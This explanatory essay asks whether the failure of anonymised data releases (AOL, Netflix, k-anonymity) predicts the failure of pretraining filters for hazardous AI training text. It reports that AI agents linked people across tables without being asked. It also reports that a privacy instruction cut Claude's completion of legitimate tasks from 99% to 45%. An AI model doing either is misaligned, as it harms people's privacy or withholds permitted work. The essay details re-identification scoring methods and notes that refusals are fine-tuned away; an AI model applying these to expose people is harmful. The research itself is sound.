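# Does the failure of anonymised data releases predict the failure of filters for hazardous training text?

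## What does removing names from data have in common with removing hazards from training text?

An anonymised data release is a set of records about people that a company, hospital or government publishes after removing the details that identify those people. A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text, called its training text. The people who prepare the records and the people who prepare the training text can both have to separate useful material from material that could do harm before release.

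In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' searches and the film-rental company Netflix published its customers' ratings, both without names, and outsiders identified people in both. Some AI developers now remove technical text about weapons and similar dangers from their models' training data. They find it with word lists and classifiers, which are programs that score text for danger. Like the staff who prepared the 2006 releases, they remove what looks sensitive without proof that the rest is safe.

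### Anonymised releases and how people undo them

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Curse of Dimensionality* describes de-identification as a range of techniques for removing or obscuring identifying information. *Heuristic anonymisation* relies on judgement. The publisher removes or blurs the details that look identifying, with no proof that the rest cannot identify anyone. For example, a town library that wants researchers to study reading habits might replace each borrower's name and card number with a random number, then publish that number with the borrower's date of birth, sex and list of loans.

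A date of birth is a *quasi-identifier*, a detail that doesn't name anyone but helps to single someone out when combined with others. Birth dates over an 80-year span take about 29,000 values, and adding the person's sex doubles that to about 58,000 combinations. If the 5,000 residents of the town were spread evenly over them, more than nine in ten would share their combination with no one else. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used date of birth, gender and zip code in this way on American medical data. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) cites her work among the early warnings. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), looking back at their own earlier attack in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, make the general point that 33 bits of information are enough to pick out one person from the population of the world. One bit is the answer to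 a yes-or-no question that halves the candidates, and 33 halvings take 8.6 billion people down to one.

*Auxiliary information* is what an attacker knows from outside the released data or model, such as the three novels that a resident's blog says she borrowed in March. A *linkage attack* matches the release against auxiliary information to recover what the publisher removed. Here, the attacker searches the library's table for a borrower with those three loans. If only one record fits, the attacker can read the rest of her loans too. Finding out which person an anonymised record belongs to is called *re-identification*.

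An *inference attack* recovers what the publisher removed by reasoning from what the publisher left in. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) gives a harmless example. Someone wants to hide that Jack Lemmon won a Best Actor award, but leaves in that he was the lead actor in *The Apartment* and that the film won the award for best lead actor. In practice, attacks mix this kind of reasoning with combining separate documents. The paper reproduces a 1987 message to Colin Powell that the American government released twice, with different passages blacked out. A reader who compares the two copies, and adds a newspaper story from a couple of years earlier, can work out that the hidden subject was debt relief for Egypt in return for passage through the Suez Canal.

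*Differential privacy* starts from a proof instead. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what a data release reveals. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces the release, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 1, including a particular person in the data makes no result more than about 2.7 times as likely. The library could meet this limit by adding random noise to its loan counts, so that a published 43 might have come from 42 or 44 real loans. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) point out in *Inferential or Differential* that this guarantee does not stop anyone from drawing conclusions about a person from other people's records. If the noisy counts show that nearly every nursing student borrows the same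 anatomy textbook, someone can guess that a particular nursing student did, whether or not her loans are in the data.

### What a model takes from its training text

A language model first learns from a *pretraining corpus*, a large collection of text such as web pages, books and scientific papers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After enough sentences about Paris, the model gives "Paris" a high probability as the continuation of "The capital of France is". In *Deep Ignorance*, a public study of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens in this way.

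*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that deleting something from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database, because nobody can pick out the parameters that hold one piece of information and blank them. The paper also distinguishes information that appears directly in a model's training corpus from "latent information", the patterns the model has absorbed across many documents. A developer can remove every page that contains a certain phone number, and the model may still produce the number because it has learned from other pages what phone numbers look like.

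Training need not stop there. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text, as when a publisher trains one on its back catalogue of recipes to get a cookery assistant. The publisher can do this without asking anyone if it has an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run without supervision. ("Weights" is another word for parameters.)

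### Why delete text when a model could learn to refuse?

Developers usually leave the dangerous material in the pretraining corpus and later train the model to decline dangerous requests. This safeguard has considerable merit if the model runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can also monitor requests and block outputs.

Publishing the weights ends that arrangement, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the refusals away. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing protections consistently fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. They quote Jain and others (2023), who explain that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has, and that a little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper. Users can also remove the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog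 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the study. Developers cannot recall the copies. The public models are also capable, and in November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

A *pretraining filter* removes chosen text from a corpus before a model is trained on it. The main reason to use one is that a model can't readily help with material it never learned, even if it doesn't refuse. For example, a model with no French in its corpus cannot translate a French letter. EleutherAI argues that, in the same way, a model that never learned the relevant material about weapons is unlikely to help with them, even if it has lost all its refusals. A *filtered model* is one that a developer has trained from scratch on a filtered corpus. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models withstood a far greater amount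 of hostile fine-tuning than models with safeguards added later.

A developer could instead try *unlearning*, which means trying to remove knowledge from a model after training: making a finished model forget French, say, while it keeps its Italian. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, explain why they and their colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked further upstream. Existing unlearning methods, they write, can struggle to eliminate harmful content fully without damaging other abilities. (Bogen and colleagues use "unlearning" more widely, so that it takes in retraining from scratch on a cleaned corpus. Researchers often call that the "gold standard" of removal, and a filtered model is one case of it.)

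Filtering has its own drawbacks. The developer must decide what to delete before an expensive training run, and the decision is imprecise. *Recall* is the share of the unwanted text that a filter catches, and *precision* is the share of the text it catches that is unwanted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter with 98% recall and 44% precision. If a filter with those figures were used to remove French from a corpus with 1,000 French pages, it would catch 980 of them, miss 20, and also remove roughly 1,250 pages in other languages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises another concern, that a model may need some knowledge of hazardous material to recognise and refuse requests for it.

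Measurement is also difficult because researchers do not want to publish a test of weapons-making knowledge. They instead test *proxy knowledge*, which is harmless or less harmful knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that specialists had written for this purpose. EleutherAI notes that this choice let the group be fairly open about its data and results.

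### The argument from precedent

Several writers have come close to comparing anonymisation with filtering. Narayanan and Shmatikov say that attacks improve over time, and they extend this lesson from anonymised data to searchable encrypted databases and machine learning meant to preserve privacy. They write that attackers used public databases to defeat schemes without provable guarantees in those areas too. Their examples all concern confidential data. Hall and colleagues apply the AOL and Netflix cases to AI, but they draw a lesson about openness, which is that public research exposed the flaws and practice improved as a result.

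The tools overlap as well. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) discusses word lists that strip private details from the training text of language models, and warns that nobody can guarantee finding every sensitive sequence, if only because of typing errors and unfamiliar formats. Bogen and colleagues, including Shmatikov, describe something very like re-identification through a model. A developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of similar people. A user then enters a few public facts about that person, such as an address and an age, and the model produces the person's likely state of health.

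No published work appears to argue explicitly that the record of anonymisation predicts how well filters for hazardous text will work. The argument below is a reconstruction that none of these writers has made.

1. Heuristic anonymisation removed, item by item, the details that looked identifying.
2. It failed because the remaining details, joined with auxiliary information, determined the missing ones.
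3. Filters also remove, item by item, the text that looks dangerous, and they leave related text behind.
4. The conditions that made re-identification cheap and checkable hold for hazardous knowledge too.

**Conclusion:** filters for hazardous text will fail in the same way.

Judging data "item by item" means deciding separately whether to keep or remove each piece. The library in the example checked its columns one at a time for names. Chen and colleagues scored each document in the corpus for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* applies the filter to single tokens. Rollings and Oard find that almost all research on detecting sensitive documents also judges each document in isolation. The argument is that these separate decisions don't show what the remaining items reveal when combined.

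Filters leave related text in the training data because developers want to keep it. A filter for dangerous biology should leave in the biology that a school or hospital needs, which is why O'Brien and colleagues test their models on high-school and college biology. In the French example, the filter would leave Latin, Italian, and all the English words that came from French.

Saying that the removed information is "determined" is a strong claim. In the library's table, the three known loans match only one record, so the attacker can tell whose it is without guessing. For filters, the equivalent claim would be that ordinary text and outside sources together leave only one possibility for the missing knowledge.

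The conditions in the fourth premise concern both expense and certainty. Linking the blog to the library's table takes one public web page and a search, and the attacker can see that only one record fits. The attacker also has plenty of time. Hall and colleagues remark that nobody could undo the publication of the anonymised data, and the same is true of published weights, so a method invented years later will still work on the old release. Hazardous knowledge would meet these conditions only if an attacker could gather the outside material at little expense and tell a correct reconstruction from a merely plausible one.

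If filters fail in the way anonymised data releases have, people will restore the removed knowledge from the surviving text and easily available outside material, with little effort, and will be able to tell that they have succeeded. Finding that a filter missed a few hundred documents would not support this prediction, because the filter never removed the knowledge in those documents.

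## How were people found in the AOL and Netflix data?

### The AOL searches

On 31 July 2006 AOL put three months of its users' searches on a public website for researchers. It had replaced every user name with a number but had not edited the searches, apart from changing capital letters and removing most punctuation. According to AOL's *500k User Session Collection* (2006), the note that came with the files, there were 21,011,340 new searches under 657,426 user numbers, or about 32 each. Each line held the user number, the words of the search, the time, and, if the user had clicked on a result, its position in the list and the website's domain.

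AOL kept the numbers because it hoped researchers would study how people reword their searches, which required seeing each person's searches in order. But the numbers also linked details that would have told a stranger little on their own. CBS News' *AOL Ousts Technology Chief* gives the example of people who look up their own names and, a few days later, search for pizzerias in their neighbourhood or the price of a prescription drug. The World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2006), a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, points out that a court had already worried about the privacy of bare search strings in *Gonzales v. Google*. Those strings, unlike AOL's data, did not show which searches came from the same person.

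Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of The New York Times identified user 4417749 within nine days of the release, and reported it on 9 August 2006 in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*. The user had searched for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", for homes sold in a subdivision of Gwinnett County, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. These searches suggested a town, a neighbourhood and, because people often look up their relatives, a family. Few people fit all three, and the reporters soon reached Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. An old schoolfriend of the family might also have searched for several Arnolds, so the reporters could not be sure they had the right person until she confirmed that the searches were hers, including "numb fingers" and "60 single men".

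Other users identified themselves more directly. *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up* (Jesdanun, 2006) reported that the searches contained Social Security numbers. The World Privacy Forum found a user who had pasted part of a password reminder, including their name, into the search box, and from that it worked out the person's home address, telephone number and doctor. A more careful search for names and numbers would have caught many of the identifying details AOL left in cases like these, but it would not have picked out the landscapers.

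The World Privacy Forum also describes outside knowledge that AOL could hardly have foreseen. The files gave the time of each search to the second, so a website's owner could look for a logged visit in AOL's data and then read that visitor's other searches. A teacher who had set an unusual homework topic might recognise a pupil's search for it and learn about the pupil's family. AOL could not have listed such facts, because they were different for every user.

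AOL took the files down on the evening of Sunday 6 August, according to its spokesman in Internet News' *AOL Leaked Search Queries* (2006), though the World Privacy Forum dates the removal a day or two later. People had copied the files to other sites by about 7 August, and two days later anyone could search them by keyword or user number on websites that AOL did not control. "This was a screw up, and we're angry and upset about it," the spokesman said. AOL fired the researcher who had released the data and the researcher's supervisor, CBS News reported, and AOL's chief technology officer, Maureen Govern, left the company.

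### What Netflix published

Netflix released its data on 2 October 2006, less than two months after the Arnold story, as part of a contest with a $1 million prize for better software for recommending films to its customers. Contestants received 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had made between December 1999 and December 2005 (Narayanan and Shmatikov, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, 2008). Each entry contained a subscriber number, a film, a score from one to five stars and a date. The average subscriber had rated about 209 films.

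Netflix told the contestants that it had removed all identifying information and left only ratings and dates. It wrote that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably, because the release was a sample of less than a tenth of the complete dataset and some of the entries had been altered.

Netflix had altered the data very little. Narayanan and Shmatikov asked some acquaintances for their own rating histories and found two of them in the release. For one person, at most 1 of 306 ratings differed from the original, and for the other, at most 5 of 229. Netflix could not have altered the data much more without spoiling its contest, because recommendation software learns from how one person's ratings go together. The sample was also larger than the company had suggested. Netflix had about 4 million subscribers at the end of 2005, so nearly one in eight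 was in the data.

As a further precaution, Netflix seems to have left out ratings that subscribers had made public on its website. This protected against only one source of auxiliary information.

### The scoring method

Suppose an attacker knows a few films that a subscriber called Ana has rated, and roughly what ratings she gave and when. Narayanan and Shmatikov's method compares these facts with every record in the Netflix release.

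1. For each film the attacker knows about, measure how close the record comes. An exact match on the stars is worth 1, and an exact match on the date is worth another 1. Both amounts shrink as the gap widens. A record that lacks the film gets nothing for it.
2. Multiply the result by 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated the film. Rare films therefore count for more.
3. Add up the results for all the films to get the record's score.
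4. Subtract the second-highest score in the dataset from the highest, and divide by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the answer is no more than 1.5, report that there is no match. Otherwise, return the record with the highest score.

As a formula, the score is

score = Σ (1/log n) × (e^(−|gap in stars|/1.5) + e^(−|gap in days|/30)),

with the sum running over the films that the attacker knows about. (The paper prints the exponents without the minus signs and absolute values, but a closer match has to score higher for the method to work.) Narayanan and Shmatikov settled on 1.5 and 30 because these values gave the best results in their experiments.

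For example, the attacker knows that Ana gave an obscure documentary four stars on 10 March and a blockbuster five stars on 1 June. One thousand subscribers rated the documentary and 100,000 rated the blockbuster, so with logarithms to base 10 the weights are 1/3 and 1/5. One record has the documentary at four stars on 13 March and the blockbuster at four stars on 1 June. It scores 0.64 for the documentary and 0.30 for the blockbuster, for a total of 0.94. Another record matches Ana's blockbuster rating and date exactly but lacks the documentary, so it scores only 0.40. If that is the second-highest score and the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.1, the first record leads by more than five standard deviations, and the attacker accepts it as Ana's. If a third record had scored 0.85, the lead would have been less than one standard deviation and the method would have returned no match.

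The last step accounts for Netflix having released only a sample of its subscribers. Ana may not be in the release, in which case the best-scoring record belongs to somebody else. To test whether the rule would reject such a false match, Narayanan and Shmatikov took facts from a random record, ran the search, deleted the record and ran the search again. The method usually found the record when it was present and usually reported no match after it was deleted. An attacker can therefore judge a match without asking Netflix or Ana, but someone piecing together a removed technical procedure may not have a similar way to check the result.

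### How many ratings are enough?

Narayanan and Shmatikov prove an upper limit on what the attacker has to know, using a simpler version of the method. It keeps every record that agrees with all the known facts and picks one of them at random. Let N be the number of records and m the number of facts, which are a random selection from Ana's record, each at least 1 − ε similar to the true value. Theorem 1 states that if

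m ≥ (log N − log ε) / (−log(1 − δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − ε the attacker ends up with a record that is at least 1 − ε − δ similar to Ana's.

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. For two whole records, it is the number of matching entries divided by the number of films that appear in either record. If two people have each rated 200 films and their ratings match on all 100 films they have in common, their similarity is 100/300, or about 0.33.

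The proof is short. Take a stranger whose record falls below the required similarity. The stranger agrees with Ana on less than a share 1 − δ of her ratings, so the chance of agreeing on all m of the known ones is below (1 − δ)^m. There are at most N such strangers, so the chance that even one of them slips through is at most N(1 − δ)^m. Setting this equal to ε and solving for m gives the bound. (The argument overlooks strangers with very long lists. They might agree with Ana on everything and still count as dissimilar because of all the other films they have rated.)

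With N = 480,189 subscribers and ε = 0.01, an attacker needs 168 ratings to find a record 89% similar to Ana's, and 26 to find one 49% similar. Adding more people to the dataset hardly protects her. In the 49% case, the attacker needs only one more rating if the number of subscribers doubles.

These figures hold for any dataset, however similar its records are, but Netflix's records were not alike. Narayanan and Shmatikov call a dataset *sparse* if few records have a close neighbour. Most Netflix subscribers had no neighbour with a similarity above 0.5, even when the comparison covered only which films they had rated, without the stars or dates. Theorem 2 covers sparse datasets, where a record that is about half similar to Ana's must be her own. The attacker needs as many facts as before, but the 26 ratings that yielded a half-right record in the general case now yield the exact one.

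Twenty-six ratings are still more than most people would mention to a colleague. The bound is this high because it allows for strangers who each agree with Ana on nearly half of her ratings. In sparse data, most strangers agree with her on far fewer. If every stranger agreed with her on only one rating in 20, the bound would be six ratings.

Counting in bits shows how much each fact narrows the search. Picking one subscriber out of 480,189 takes log₂(480,189), or about 19 bits. Knowing that the subscriber rated a film that 1,000 people rated provides log₂(480,189/1,000), or about 9 bits, while a blockbuster with 200,000 ratings provides barely more than 1 bit. Suppose Ana has rated two films with 1,000 ratings each, and people who rated one are no more likely than anyone else to have rated the other. Together the films provide about 18 bits. On average, only about two people in the dataset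 would have rated both by chance, and knowing whether Ana liked one of the films might be enough to identify her.

Ratings of real films are seldom independent, and Narayanan and Shmatikov warn against adding up the bits each film contributes. If two films have the same director, perhaps 600 of the 1,000 people who rated one also rated the other. Learning that Ana rated the second film as well adds only 0.7 bits to the original 9, and 600 candidates remain. Knowing the date of one of her ratings to within three days helps much more, adding another 5.7 bits if people rated that film at an even pace over one year.

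By the same arithmetic, sampling did little to protect subscribers. To rule out a false match, an attacker has to single Ana out from all 4 million subscribers, which takes about 22 bits of information. Netflix withheld seven of every eight records, but this added only three bits to what the attacker needed, and one approximate date supplies more than that.

Combining quasi-identifiers was already an old idea in 2006, and Narayanan and Shmatikov traced it in 2019 through at least 60 years of research. Their attack dropped the assumption that a publisher could tell in advance which details would help to identify people. Anonymisation methods such as k-anonymity, which requires each combination of quasi-identifiers to fit at least k records, begin by sorting the columns into identifying and sensitive ones. In the Netflix data, any film could be both. A film helped to identify Ana if somebody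 knew she had rated it, and it was sensitive if she didn't want people to know that.

### Simulations, and a test on real people

Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the attack mainly by simulation. They took a subscriber's record from the release, drew a few ratings from it, added errors, and checked whether the altered ratings still identified that record alone.

| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
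|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates up to 14 days off | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates up to 3 days off | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, two of them possibly wrong, with no dates | 84% |

Two ratings and their dates did not single out 32% of subscribers, but even for them the attacker lacked only about 3 bits of information on average, equivalent to choosing among eight people. In some cases, knowing how many films a person had rated, to within 50%, more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. The condition that the films be less popular was easy to meet, since 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the top 500.

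The percentages measure how distinctive the records were. They do not measure the share of subscribers for whom an attacker could have learned eight ratings, because the simulated attacker took the ratings from the release itself.

Narayanan and Shmatikov ran a test with real outside information from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. IMDb's terms restricted automated copying, so they used data from only a few dozen users. Two of these users matched Netflix records very strongly. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up for one user and 15 above it for the other, while for nearly everyone else the gap was no more than 2. The 28-deviation match depended mainly on the star ratings, and the other mainly on the dates.

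Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps of that size are very hard to attribute to chance. The failure to match the other IMDb users is less informative, because many of them were presumably not Netflix customers and most Netflix customers were not in the release. Narayanan and Shmatikov present the test as a proof of concept and draw no conclusion about the percentage of IMDb users an attacker could identify.

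One of the two people had rated films on Netflix, including political documentaries and dramas about the life of Jesus, and his public IMDb page did not show these ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov used them to guess at his politics and religion. In the terms of the previous section, they obtained the ratings by a linkage attack and the opinions by inference. The ratings were as certain as the match itself, but the guesses were less certain because a person can admire a film for reasons unrelated to his beliefs.

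Identifying a subscriber's record can also expose what she does online later. Narayanan and Shmatikov imagine a subscriber called Alice whose record has been identified and who then opens a new account under an invented name. If she discusses a few of the films she once rated on Netflix, anyone who has the release can trace the new account back to her.

### AI agents repeat both attacks

Two computer scientists identified people in the Netflix data using a scoring method they built for the purpose, and two reporters identified Arnold in the AOL data. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* whether AI agents could do the same work from plain instructions. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running a program or searching the web.

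For the Netflix case, Ko and colleagues drew 1,000 subscribers at random from the original release and gave the agent two to eight ratings from one of them. They had first moved, on average, half of the ratings up or down by a star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The agent could write and run code but could not use the web. They repeated the experiment with three different samples and ran a version of the 2008 method on the same data. That method needs a tolerance, which is the largest gap between two dates that still counts as a match.

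| Ratings known | 2008 method, 14-day tolerance | 2008 method, 21-day tolerance | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Ko and colleagues lead with GPT-5's result for two known ratings, which was 79.2% against 56.0% for the old method. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the old method there, and its results varied widely between samples. When the researchers read through the failures, they found that Claude often left several plausible candidates, while GPT-5 went on to use weaker clues, such as which date was nearer. The 56.0% is also a rather low baseline, because the old method's 14-day tolerance rejects about a third of the true dates when dates are up to 21 days off. The fairer comparison is with 60.2%.

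The pools were also small. Identifying one person among 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, compared with about 19 for the 480,189 subscribers in the full Netflix release, so the 79.2% can't be compared directly with the 68% that Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained from two ratings. The experiment provides little evidence on whether agents would beat the old method on the full release, but it does show that a general-purpose model can carry out this kind of attack without anyone designing a scoring rule for it.

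The AOL searches came with no list of candidates, so Ko and colleagues gave a Gemini agent access to the web. They looked for users with more than 200 searches and some sign of where they lived, and excluded people who had searched for their own names or pasted in a CV. (They report about 1,612,860 such histories, which cannot be a count of users, since AOL released only 657,426 user numbers.) They then selected 40 of the remaining histories in which the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests kept coming up. The researchers could corroborate 10 of the agent's identifications from public sources.

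The researchers chose histories that looked promising, so ten out of 40 is not an estimate for AOL users in general. Unlike Thelma Arnold, the people identified did not confirm the result. Still, the agent worked much as the reporters had, 20 years after AOL withdrew the data. In one case it began with searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and particular venues, none of which identified anyone on its own, and found a single person in public records who fitted them all.

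Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents would identify people without being told to. They invented pairs of ten-record tables with exactly one person in common, then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 in at most 25%. When asked to find a match, GPT-5 succeeded in 80% to 90% of cases and Claude in 85% to 100%. Matching is easy with only ten records per table, so these figures reflect how readily the models link people more than how well they can do it.

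An instruction to protect privacy largely stopped the linking, but the models also completed fewer legitimate tasks. When the user asked for a particular person, the instruction cut Claude's success at linking from 98% to 3% and the share of legitimate tasks it completed from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's success at linking fell from 85% to 2%, while its share of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 87% to 82%.

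### From film ratings to ordinary writing

The Netflix attackers worked from a table of films, star ratings and dates. Most online writing isn't structured this way, which for years gave some protection to people who posted under pseudonyms. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) set out to identify such people from their posts.

The researchers needed test cases with known answers, so they began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and account handles. An agent then searched the web for each person. It correctly named 226 of the 338 (67% recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (90% precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

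Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on real redacted material, interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the agent identified nine, by the researchers' own judgement, and misidentified two others. Ko and colleagues identified six people from the same interviews. From 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, their agent identified only one person, a member of their own research group.

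Web searches are hard to study systematically, so Lermen and colleagues also built a four-step method modelled on the Netflix attack. First, a language model condenses each person's posts into a short profile. Software then turns each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles have similar numbers, and picks the 100 closest candidates. A language model reads those candidates and chooses one, or none. Finally, a model gives the choice a confidence score, and the attacker discards any answer below a chosen threshold. The 2008 attack used the gap between the best and second-best scores for the same purpose.

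The main test tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the threshold set for 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of them. Without the step where a model reads and compares the candidates, it found 4.4%. A version of the Netflix attack that used 332 yes-or-no features, such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. Much of the advantage therefore came from reading the text, since the Netflix attack could use only details that someone had already coded as features.

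People who link their accounts in public are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, even after software has removed the links. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. They expect their rate of wrong answers to apply better to real targets than their recall does, because an attacker can always decline to guess. But every LinkedIn profile in the main test had a matching account, whereas a real attacker would often be looking for someone who has no account in the data.

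They examined that problem with Reddit users, splitting each user's comments into an earlier and a later part with a year's gap between them, then trying to match the two parts among 10,000 candidates. They calculated that if only one search in 10,000 had a match to find, the attack could still reach about 9% recall at 90% precision. Extending the trend to a million candidates, this time with a match for every search, they estimated a recall of about 35%, a figure they describe as coarse.

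Another Reddit experiment comes closest to the original Netflix attack. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who discussed films both in Reddit's largest film community and in smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as if they came from different accounts. The attacker saw only film titles, dates, and opinions that a model had extracted from the posts. Using the same extracted reviews, the new method found 2.8% of the users at 99% precision, and the Netflix method found none. The 2.8% figure is low because there was little to match: 48% of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the new method found 3.1% of the users with a single film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

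## Did better anonymisation fix the problem, and how often does it fail?

Researchers began fixing anonymisation several years before AOL and Netflix released their data. Each fix stopped the attack that prompted it, but someone then found another attack that it did not stop.

### The governor's hospital records

The Group Insurance Commission buys health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts. In the 1990s it gave researchers a file of medical records on about 135,000 employees and their relatives, and sold a copy to industry, because it believed the records were anonymous. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes how she linked the file to names. For $20 she bought the Cambridge voter list, which gave each voter's name and address, as well as their ZIP code, birth date and sex, which were also in the medical file.

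William Weld, the governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the voter list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. Sweeney could use those details to find his diagnoses and medications. She also estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans probably shared their combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code with nobody else.

Her remedy was *k-anonymity*, which she developed with Pierangela Samarati. The publisher decides which columns are quasi-identifiers, then makes their values less precise or deletes them until each combination of values in those columns appears in at least k rows. The imaginary clinic below has done this with k = 2 and publishes only the last three columns.

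| Birth date (withheld) | ZIP code (withheld) | Decade of birth | Start of ZIP code | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 1961 | 02138 | 1960s | 0213 | Asthma |
| 9 July 1964 | 02139 | 1960s | 0213 | Asthma |
| 21 January 1972 | 02141 | 1970s | 0214 | Migraine |
| 2 May 1975 | 02142 | 1970s | 0214 | Hay fever |
| 30 October 1978 | 02141 | 1970s | 0214 | Eczema |

Suppose a neighbour knows that a patient called Rosa was born on 2 May 1975 and lives in 02142. The neighbour can tell that her record is one of the last three rows, but not which one. A larger k would hide her in a bigger group but leave researchers with less detail.

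### Three ways around k-anonymity

The clinic's first two patients both have asthma, so a neighbour who can't tell which row belongs to the patient born in 1961 still learns the condition. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues estimate how often this might happen. If 60,000 records fall into groups of five and each patient has one of three equally common conditions, everyone in one group in 81 will have the same condition, which exposes about 740 people. Background knowledge can also reveal a patient's condition in a mixed group. If the neighbour knows that Rosa has clear skin and has never had a migraine, only hay fever is left.

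Their repair, *ℓ-diversity*, requires each group to contain a good spread of sensitive values. In one version a group passes if

−Σ p log p ≥ log ℓ,

where p is the share of the group with each condition and the sum runs over the conditions. The asthma group scores zero and passes only if ℓ = 1, which is no protection. Rosa's group, with three equally common conditions, passes for ℓ = 3. A group with nine cases of asthma and one of migraine passes only up to about ℓ = 1.4, even though it contains two conditions, because a guess of asthma would nearly always be right.

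Suppose Rosa also went to a second clinic about the same complaint. That clinic publishes its own table, in which her group has back pain, hay fever and influenza. Both tables are 2-anonymous and Rosa's group in each is diverse, but hay fever is the only condition her two groups share. Sweeney had already warned about repeated releases and advised a publisher to base each new table on the last one, but two clinics that don't know about each other's tables can't do this.

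In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) measured how often comparing two anonymised releases reveals a person's occupation. From each of two census databases, they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common and anonymised the samples separately with k = 5. Comparing the anonymised samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one database and about 60% in the other. In the second database, it narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer for about 95% of the shared people. These figures assume an attacker who knows that a person is in both samples and can find the right group in each.

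Ganta and colleagues then added ℓ-diversity and also tried *t-closeness*. T-closeness requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. Both methods helped somewhat, but many people remained exposed, because two groups with varied sensitive values can still have only one value in common. The extra protection also made the data much coarser. In the second database, the average group grew from 45 people under k-anonymity alone to nearly 450 with ℓ-diversity and about 1,300 with t-closeness.

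A more recent attack works without a second table or any facts about the people in the first. An anonymiser may try to keep data useful by never hiding more than k-anonymity requires. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) showed that an attacker can reason backwards from this rule. For example, in a table of age group and car ownership, two rows might read "over 65, hidden". If both people owned cars, or neither did, their rows would already have matched and the anonymiser would have hidden nothing, so exactly one of them owns a car. Anyone who knows that one of them has never driven can then work out that the other owns a car.

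Cohen proved that, for some kinds of data, this reasoning recovers hidden detail about a fixed share of the records, however large the dataset. It works even if the publisher has treated every column as a quasi-identifier, so it also defeats ℓ-diversity and t-closeness. But Cohen constructed the data for the proof, had not tried the attack on real anonymisation software, and knew of no free package guaranteed to hide as little detail as possible. The theorem rules out a general promise of safety for these methods without showing that ordinary published tables leak in this way.

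### Guessing what the attacker knows

All these methods depend on a guess about the attacker. Sweeney formally assumed that the data holder can identify which details may also appear in outside sources. She acknowledged that a mistake would make people easier to identify, and suggested that contracts and policies could help. With ℓ-diversity, the publisher also has to guess how many conditions an attacker could rule out. Neither method allows for a table that another organisation might publish later.

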